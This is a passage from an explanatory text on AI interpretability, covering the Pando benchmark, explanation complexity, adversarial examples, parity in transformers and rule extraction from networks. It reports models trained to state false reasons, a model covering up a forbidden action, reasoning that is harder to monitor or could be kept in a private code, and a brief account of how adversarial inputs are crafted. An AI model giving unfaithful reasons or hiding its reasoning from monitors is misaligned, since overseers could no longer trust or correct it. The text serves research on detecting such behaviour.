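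A language model can also generate reasons for its own output. This method takes the least work, and people can read the result without tools. MYCIN assembled its answers to WHY from a record of the run, whereas a language model generates its reasons the way it generates any other text. A faithful explanation describes what actually determined the output, and the model's reasons may or may not do so.

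### The Pando benchmark

Researchers rarely know what a large network computes, so they can't easily check an explanation of it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by hiding known rules in language models and testing which methods help predict the models' decisions.

Each model answers a yes/no question about a case with ten named fields. The three scenarios are buying a car (with fields such as brand, colour and price), choosing a film, and judging whether a request violates a policy. For each model, the researchers drew a random decision tree with one to four tests on every path. They trained Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples, and kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95% of new cases. This produced 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, tree depth and type of explanation.

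The models had three kinds of training in explaining themselves:

- Some learned only to answer, without giving reasons.
- Some learned to add the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight is low and the risk is above 70".
- Some learned to add a false reason from a second tree that used entirely different fields.

A stronger language model, GPT-5.1, then acted as the investigator. It received ten of a model's decisions, usually with one tool's output for the same ten cases, and proposed a rule to explain the decisions. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's actual decisions, averaged over scenarios and depths.

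| What the investigator received | Models without reasons | Models with true reasons | Models with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
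| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Every row after the first also includes the ten decisions. RelP is a refined form of gradient attribution. The logit lens converts a model's internal values at each layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

When the models' stated reasons were true, asking for them worked better than any tool that examined the models' internals. When the models gave no reasons or false ones, gradients and RelP raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. The other tools did not reliably improve accuracy. In two of the three conditions, accuracy was 1.7 and 2.3 points lower with circuit tracing than with the plain examples. One possible reason is the volume of circuit tracing's output, which the researchers had to cut to about 200,000 tokens.

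Even with true reasons, almost a fifth of the predictions were wrong. Each reason probably covers only the path its case took, and ten cases can't reach all 16 leaves of a tree with four tests. Someone who reads ten traces from a rule-based system has the same problem, but can also read the rules.

The number of tests strongly affected every method. For models without reasons, RelP reached 96.6% when the hidden tree had one test and 60.8% when every path had four, compared with 94.4% and 57.2% for the ten decisions alone. RelP was more useful for identifying which fields mattered. It raised the average score from 61.6% to 78.4%, where 100% means naming exactly the right fields. Exact limits, such as a price of 40,000, were much harder to recover. RelP's lead was also larger when the investigator had less other information. With three decisions instead of ten, it grew to about 10 points when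 the stated reasons were missing or false.

Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools were detecting by comparing the scores each one gave to the fields in the car models. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for plain gradients, but at most about 2% for the other tools they analysed. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. A model processing text about a BMW has to represent the brand somewhere, whether or not its decision depends on the brand. The lens can detect that representation, but an investigator needs to know whether the model uses it.

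Gradients did only about as well as a simple program that never looked inside the models. The program generated random trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions, and took a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, somewhat below RelP. It had an advantage, though, because it considered only trees and the hidden rule was a tree.

The researchers also let an AI agent, Claude Code, try to improve the investigator. It ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, with features, attention weights and other internal data. Its best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP.

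Pando is limited because its models are small, their rules are artificial, and every relevant fact appears as a labelled field in the input. Zhong and colleagues treat this as an easy case, so they find it worrying that most tools failed even here. But it may not have been easy for the autoencoders and transcoders. They existed before the models learned their rules, so their dictionaries may lack features for those rules. The investigator also picked its ten cases at random, whereas a real one would choose cases to test its suspicions.

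### Interpretability research in late 2026

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain entire networks. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had replaced ambitious reverse engineering with work on specific safety problems. Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking networks down into interpretable components, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up something it was not allowed to do.

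Lindsey also says the team still wants to look inside models because newer ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Pando's terms, the condition in which a model gives no reasons is becoming more common.

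Other recent results are more favourable to reading a network's parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what single neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A standard description of what activates this neuron doesn't include the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model's knowledge of a fact usually involves many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

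Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a technique that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, and it revealed reasoning that did not appear in the model's output. They also found that a much larger amount of automatic processing underlies these concepts, and the technique does not show it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) presented an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate values in a model's reasoning. If a network computed "needy" before reaching a decision, a tool like this might find it.

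In May, Anthropic published a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing that feature will change the model's behaviour. This fits Pando's results because it focuses on how a network uses a representation rather than on what it represents. But predicting the effect of changing a feature is a different test from predicting decisions on new cases, so the finding doesn't overturn Pando's result for circuit tracing.

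### Which models are costlier to explain

Another way to compare models is by how much computation an exact explanation takes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for decision trees, single neurons and networks with several layers, all with yes/no inputs.

| Task | Decision tree | Single neuron | Network with several layers |
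|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest number of changes that alters the output | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Check whether some values guarantee the output | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | harder still |
| Count the cases with given values that get a "yes" | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast.

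The third row may seem surprising, because people usually consider trees easier to interpret than weighted sums. A neuron's inputs contribute independently to its sum, so a program can rank them by how much fixing each one raises the lowest possible sum. For Ana, residence and small savings each raise it by 3 points, her pension by 2, and her low income and dependant by 1 each. The program fixes the inputs in that order and assumes the worst about the rest. With residence and savings fixed, the sum could still be as low as 3. Fixing the pension too guarantees at least 5, which is enough for the grant, so {R, not S, P} is the smallest sufficient reason. In a tree, how much it helps to fix one input depends on which others the program has already fixed, so no simple ranking works.

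Counting, by contrast, is easier for a tree than for a single neuron. A program can quickly count the cases that reach a "yes" in a tree by adding up the cases at its "yes" leaves. For a neuron, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach a total, which is hard if the weights are long numbers. The count is fast if the weights are small whole numbers such as 3 and 2, and a program can quickly approximate it for any single neuron. Neither shortcut works for networks with several layers.

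To find the smallest sufficient reason in such a network, a program has to search among sets of inputs, and even checking a single candidate is a hard problem. Barceló and colleagues also showed that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, under a standard type of assumption about these complexity classes and for weights with a limited number of digits.

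Like the earlier results on NP-hardness, these results describe only the worst case, and they measure a computer's work rather than a reader's understanding. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Whether a tree or a single neuron is easier to explain depends on the task, but a network with several layers is never easier than either on any of the four tasks.

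### Small changes with large effects

Ben can see from the income rule at what income his grant would end. A network's output can also change abruptly, but nothing in the network marks where this happens. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change the output, such as a photograph with changes too small for people to notice.

Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1 and a brightness from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.001 and darkening the others by the same amount raises the sum by 10, though no pixel visibly changes. The gradient shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel, so an attacker can use the same method that scores inputs for an explanation.

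Marques-Silva notes that adversarial examples have a well-known link to explanations. The pixels altered to create an adversarial example must include a contrastive explanation, and therefore at least one pixel from every sufficient reason. If a computer could prove that part of a photograph guarantees the network's output, changing the rest could not change that output.

Such a proof is difficult for a network. In a common design, each unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Once a solver has fixed which units output 0, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about as many as the hundred small trees described earlier. Solvers can check small networks exactly, but in 2025 they still could not check the most advanced networks this way.

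A tester can instead estimate the answer by fixing some inputs, choosing the others at random and counting how often the output stays the same. But the effects of random changes to 10,000 pixels mostly cancel out, so a network's output can stay the same in thousands of these tests and still change when someone chooses the pixel values deliberately.

### Why transformers find parity hard to learn

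Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also have trouble with highly sensitive functions such as parity. Researchers had worked out weights by hand that let a transformer compute parity, but training on long inputs usually failed to find such weights.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the failure by looking at what happens when the weights change slightly. Suppose a transformer has outputs of 1 and −1, and someone changes all its weights by a tiny random amount. They prove that for very long inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least about

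average sensitivity / number of inputs

For parity, the average sensitivity equals the number of inputs, so this value is 1, however small the change to the weights. For a function that copies its first input, this value shrinks towards 0 as inputs get longer. Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated, because almost any step away from them ruins the result, yet training has to reach them through small steps.

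Hahn and Rofin's experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits agree with this. Small changes to the weights harmed a transformer that had learned parity, and the harm grew with input length. For three less sensitive functions, the harm was far smaller and hardly grew. They acknowledge that their theorem concerns very long inputs and which solutions are available, not how training proceeds.

The same tendency affects how a transformer fills gaps in its data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions with ten inputs, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible cases. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a finding by Vasudeva and others that lower sensitivity is associated with greater robustness. But a low average can hide fragile cases, as it did for the benefit with 20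 conditions, so it doesn't rule out adversarial examples.

More recent work separates what a transformer can compute from what it can learn. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. Its output depends on ratios of weighted sums, and the average sensitivity of such a function can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of inputs, while parity's grows in proportion to that number. Two layers are enough under special assumptions, and four are enough in a more realistic design. Current language models have many more than four layers, so their difficulty with parity comes from learning it.

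The difficulty largely disappears if the model writes down, after each input, whether the count so far is odd or even. Like the intermediate conclusions in the short rule set for parity, each written step depends only on the previous step and the next input. In Hahn and Rofin's experiment, transformers that wrote such steps remained stable even with about 300 inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive an upper limit on the error for new cases. This limit grows in proportion to the input length with written steps and exponentially without them. They assume that training finds a solution at least as stable as one they constructed.

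The steps a neural network writes out look like a trace, and sometimes the network does depend on them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on a family of problems that includes parity. Models that wrote out a running result solved problems of every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased that result. Larger public models lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems when they had to answer without their written reasoning. Shuffling the sentences in that reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did.

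This shows that the text carries information the model needs, but a reader may still misunderstand it. He and colleagues point out that their proofs don't require the steps to be faithful or readable. A model could write the steps in a private code and depend on them just as much.

Training can also remove the steps from a network's written output. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example in which a transformer has to find the parity of four secret inputs out of eight. It first learns to write the parity of each pair and then combine the two results. In later stages of training, the researchers replace these intermediate results with blanks, and the network learns to compute the same values internally, so someone reading only its text would no longer see them.

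## Can a neural network be turned into rules?

A program can turn the neuron that computes the housing grant back into rules. The neuron gives the grant if 3R − 3S + L + D + 2P ≥ 5, so the program looks for minimal sets of input values that guarantee a sum of at least 5. It finds Ana's two sufficient reasons, {R, not S, P} and {R, not S, L, D}, and writes each as a rule. The program doesn't recover the concept "needy", because the neuron never computed it.

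For larger networks, researchers attempt an exact translation into rules, train a rule-based model to imitate the network, or design the network so that people can read its weights as rules.

### Exact translation

Translation is simplest if every input and every unit can only be 0 or 1. Each unit is then a yes/no function of its inputs. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 if

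1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

When C is 0, the neuron outputs 1 if either A or B is 1. When C is 1, it outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1. Its formula is therefore "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)". A program can write such a formula for every neuron and substitute each layer's formulas into those of the next layer, until the output depends only on the inputs.

Shi and colleagues translated a small neural network into a diagram. The network distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels, and it classified 98.74% of the test images correctly. The diagram had 5,900 nodes, too many for anyone to understand by reading, but a program could use it to find sufficient reasons for the network's classifications. For one image of a zero, the shortest sufficient reason was three white pixels. When the researchers kept those three and redrew the rest to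 look like a one, the network still classified the image as a zero.

Many networks use units that output their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradual version of the housing grant, which falls from 3,000 at an income of 17,000 to zero at 23,000, needs only two of them:

payment = 3,000 − 0.5 × max(0, income − 17,000) + 0.5 × max(0, income − 23,000)

A program can turn the network into a tree in which each branch point tests whether a unit's sum is positive and each leaf holds the linear formula that remains.

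| Income | Units with a positive sum | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17,000 | none | 3,000 |
| 17,000 to 23,000 | first | 11,500 − 0.5 × income |
| above 23,000 | both | 0 |

Two tests allow four leaves, but one is never reached because no income makes only the second unit's sum positive. In general, the tree has one level for each unit, so 30 units allow more than a billion leaves. Monke, Fresz and colleagues reduce the work in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025). Their program builds only the branches that the training data follow, and adds others if a new case needs them. They estimate that it could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, though it might need up to 630 gigabytes of memory. By the same kind of estimate, an earlier program would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

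Many of the possible leaves are unreachable. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) shows that the tree grows only polynomially as the layers get wider, if the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden layers stay fixed. For example, if income is the only input, a single layer of 30 units can divide incomes into at most 31 ranges.

Besides the tree's size, its tests can make it hard to understand. When a network has several inputs, each test compares a weighted sum of them with a limit. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they summarize them as scores for how much each input contributed. Unlike most attributions, these scores come directly from the network's exact calculation, but they are not rules.

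### A majority vote of eleven

A single neuron can easily compute a majority vote, but expressing the vote as rules takes a long list, as with the award for any ten of twenty qualifications. Suppose a neuron outputs "yes" if at least six of its 11 inputs are "yes". Expressing this in terms of individual inputs takes 462 minimal rules, one for each choice of six inputs.

No shorter list of such rules exists. Two different groups of six inputs have at most five inputs in common. If one rule covered both the case where only the first group is "yes" and the case where only the second group is, it could require a "yes" only from the shared inputs. It would then also apply when only those inputs are "yes", and give the wrong answer. So each of the 462 groups needs its own rule.

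A decision tree for the same vote needs 924 leaves. A decision diagram, in which branches can rejoin, needs only 36 tests, because branches with the same number of "yes" and "no" answers so far can merge. Shi and colleagues give a general construction that keeps such diagrams small if the neuron's weights are small whole numbers, but the diagrams grow quickly as the weights become more precise. In one experiment with a single neuron and 256 pixels, weights with two digits of precision gave 98.6% accuracy. With five digits, the program ran out of memory in all ten attempts.

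If the rule language allows conditions of the form "at least M of these N", one rule is enough. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, searched for such rules in networks with many layers. Generally, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Its inputs are the outputs of other units, so a reader would still need to know what those units represent. Extracting rules for every layer isn't a good solution because each layer's errors feed into the next. Odense argues that rules and networks differ mainly in complexity and don't perform fundamentally different kinds of computation.

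### Training rules to imitate a network

Another method uses only the network's outputs and ignores its weights. A program feeds the network many cases, records the outputs and trains a decision tree, called a surrogate, to predict them. The surrogate's fidelity, as *NN2Rules* (2022) defines the term, is the share of test cases in which it agrees with the network.

The method works for any model whose outputs one can record. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) applies it to a boosted-tree model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The paper also extracts contrastive rules, which describe cases that would get the other prediction.

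| Maximum tests per path | Fidelity | Contrastive rules per case, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.1% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 94.0% | 7.4 |
| 5 | 94.8% | 14.4 |

The deeper trees imitate the model better but give the reader more to work through.

An explanation with high fidelity can still be wrong about what would change a decision. Suppose the city replaced its rules with the housing neuron, and someone explained the neuron with the four-leaf tree described earlier. The tree ignores income and dependants, but it is wrong only in Ben's case, so its fidelity is 97%. Both models give Ana the grant. If her pension ended, the neuron would still give it to her, because she would then be in Ben's position, with a low income and a dependant. The tree would wrongly predict that she loses it.

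Five other cases differ from Ben's in only one input. In each, the tree is wrong about what happens if that input changes to match Ben's. So an error in 3% of cases produces a wrong answer about a possible change in another 16%.

The same thing happens with numerical limits. Suppose a network has learned the correct income limit of 20,000, but its surrogate puts the limit at 20,500. If 5% of applicants earn between these amounts, the two models agree on at least 95% of applicants. Both models refuse Ben after his pay rise to 20,900. Under the surrogate's limit, an income of 20,400 would be low enough, but if he reduced his hours to earn that, the network would refuse him again.

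Fidelity also depends on which cases one counts. Among the more realistic applicants described earlier, 22.5% are in Ben's position, so the four-leaf tree's fidelity would fall from 97% to 77.5%. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity only for a stated distribution of cases, which can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate.

Some surrogates imitate a model only around one case. This can make them less informative about what would change the output, because the invented cases used to build them may all fall on the same side of the model's decision boundary. If every invented loan applicant near the real one is refused, a tree that refuses everybody has perfect fidelity but contains no information about how to get the loan. For a German credit dataset, State and colleagues' local trees had an average fidelity of 95.2%, but yielded a contrastive rule, which describes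 what would lead to a different decision, for only 65% of the cases.

*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) therefore measures fidelity by distances to the point where the decision changes. Its program first finds the smallest input changes that reverse the model's decision, then uses them to check and improve the surrogate. This addresses Ben's problem directly, although the program has to query the original model to find those changes.

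A surrogate can agree with a network in every available case while using different inputs. If all pensioners in the data, and no one else, have a free bus pass, a tree could test for the pass while the network uses the pension. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between outputs external fidelity, and distinguishes it from internal fidelity, which is agreement in how those outputs are reached.

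A faithful surrogate isn't necessarily a good replacement for the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and a simple weighted sum to imitate the network. The sum accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. A weighted sum trained on actual costs accounted for 78% of that variation, and the network accounted for 87%. Someone who wants a simple model to replace the network may therefore do better to train one on the original data.

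### Networks with readable weights

A formula is in disjunctive normal form if it is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". The housing grant in this form is

(R and not S and P) or (R and not S and L and D)

A neural model in disjunctive normal form has the same structure. One layer has units that behave like "and", and the next has units that behave like "or". Inputs are 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". An "and" unit with weights wᵢ computes

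sum of wᵢxᵢ + largest |wᵢ| − sum of |wᵢ|

and counts as true if the result is above 0. For the pension alternative, the weights could be 6 for R, −6 for S and 6 for P, so the unit adds 6 − 18 = −12 to the weighted sum. Carl meets all three conditions and gets 18 − 12 = 6, which is true. If he moved away, he would get 6 − 12 = −6, which is false. An "or" unit adds 12 instead of subtracting it, so one true condition is enough.

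Ordinary training can adjust these weights in small steps, but it rarely leaves them all equal. The usual translation into logic, called thresholding, deletes weights below some limit and sets the rest to 6 or −6. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) shows why this loses accuracy. In its example, an "and" unit has two conditions with weights of size 6 and three with weights of size 2. The unit is true when both conditions with larger weights hold and at least two of the three with smaller weights do, which happens in four of the 32 possible cases. If thresholding keeps all five conditions, the resulting rule covers only one of those four cases. If it drops the three with smaller weights, the rule covers all four but also four others in which the unit is false.

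The unit contains a small majority vote, so it needs three rules, one for each pair of light conditions. Baugh and colleagues' method finds these rules and replaces the unit with three new ones. They tested it on ten datasets and measured how much the F1 score fell after translation. This score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The table shows six of the datasets:

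| Dataset | Loss with thresholding | Loss with disentangling |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Genes in budding yeast | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Cars | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Monk (artificial puzzles) | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Health data (CDC) | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Forest cover | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Across all ten datasets, thresholding lowered performance by between 0.031 and 0.316, and disentangling lowered it by between 0.003 and 0.043. Forest cover was the only dataset on which disentangling did worse than thresholding.

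Some of the remaining loss occurs in the "or" units. The new method only works for inputs of exactly 1 or −1, but these units can receive intermediate values such as 0.54, so Baugh and colleagues still use thresholding there. The time needed to split an "and" unit also grows exponentially with its number of inputs. But the resulting programs can be short. For the health data, the program had about 28 rules, averaging two conditions each, while an ordinary decision tree had more than 31,000 branches and scored only slightly higher (0.871 against 0.861).

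The rules use yes/no conditions, so numerical inputs must first be converted into them. For the health data, the model learned cutoffs, which give readable conditions such as "income above 20,000". For forest cover, a separate neural network produced the conditions. The rules were readable, but the conditions in them had no stated meaning.

### When a network supplies the facts

Hybrid systems often deliberately divide the work between a network, which recognizes things in images, sound or text, and an inference engine, which applies rules to the network's output. Michel--Delétie and Sarker review such systems in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* and say they are attractive because networks handle raw data well and rules can use expert knowledge directly. They also point out that researchers generally assess interpretability themselves.

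Suppose the housing office scans payslips and uses a network to read the numbers. If the network misreads Ben's income of 19,900 as 29,900, the rules refuse him. The trace correctly shows that the family rule failed because 29,900 is not below 20,000, but it doesn't show why the network read a 2 instead of a 1. When MYCIN printed "You said so", the doctor could at least remember what she had typed and why.

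Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to distinguish images of the digits 1 and 2. The networks were similarly accurate, at 98.2% and 96.9%. But reversing the first network's answer took a minimum of 11.8 changed pixels, averaged over all possible images, while reversing the second's took only 3.6. For some test images, changing one of the 256 pixels reversed the second network's answer.

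The rules can still show which readings need checking. An office could calculate the contrastive explanations for each decision and have a clerk check any fact that could reverse the decision on its own. That would include Ben's income but not Ana's.

A worse problem can arise if the network learns its facts only from final decisions. The housing formula treats a low income and a dependant alike, because it either requires both or ignores both. A network could therefore output "low income" for a child's birth certificate and "dependant" for a small payslip. Every decision would still be right, but many of the traces would be false. Someone has to check the network's facts separately to prevent this.

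### When a language model writes the rules

A language model can also write the rules, as in the tax software by Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues described earlier. The finished program runs without the model. An official can read it, trace any decision, and apply the same tests and proofs they would to a program written by a person.

The official can't see why the model wrote a particular rule. The model can give a reason in a comment, but that may not be the real reason. This matters less than it would if the model made each decision itself, because comments don't affect what the program does. A wrong comment can still mislead a reviewer, so testing the program and comparing it with the regulation is safer than relying on the model's explanation.

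Other systems use a language model in every case to turn the applicant's letter into facts, and an inference engine then applies fixed rules to those facts. If Ben writes that his niece stays with him "most of the week", the model has to record either one dependant or none. The trace starts from that recorded fact and doesn't show that the letter was ambiguous. But an official can compare the fact with the letter, which is much easier than finding out why a network misread a pixel.

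If the model also writes new rules for each case, two applicants with the same facts may get different decisions. The office would then need to store the rules with every decision and compare them to check whether it treated applicants alike.
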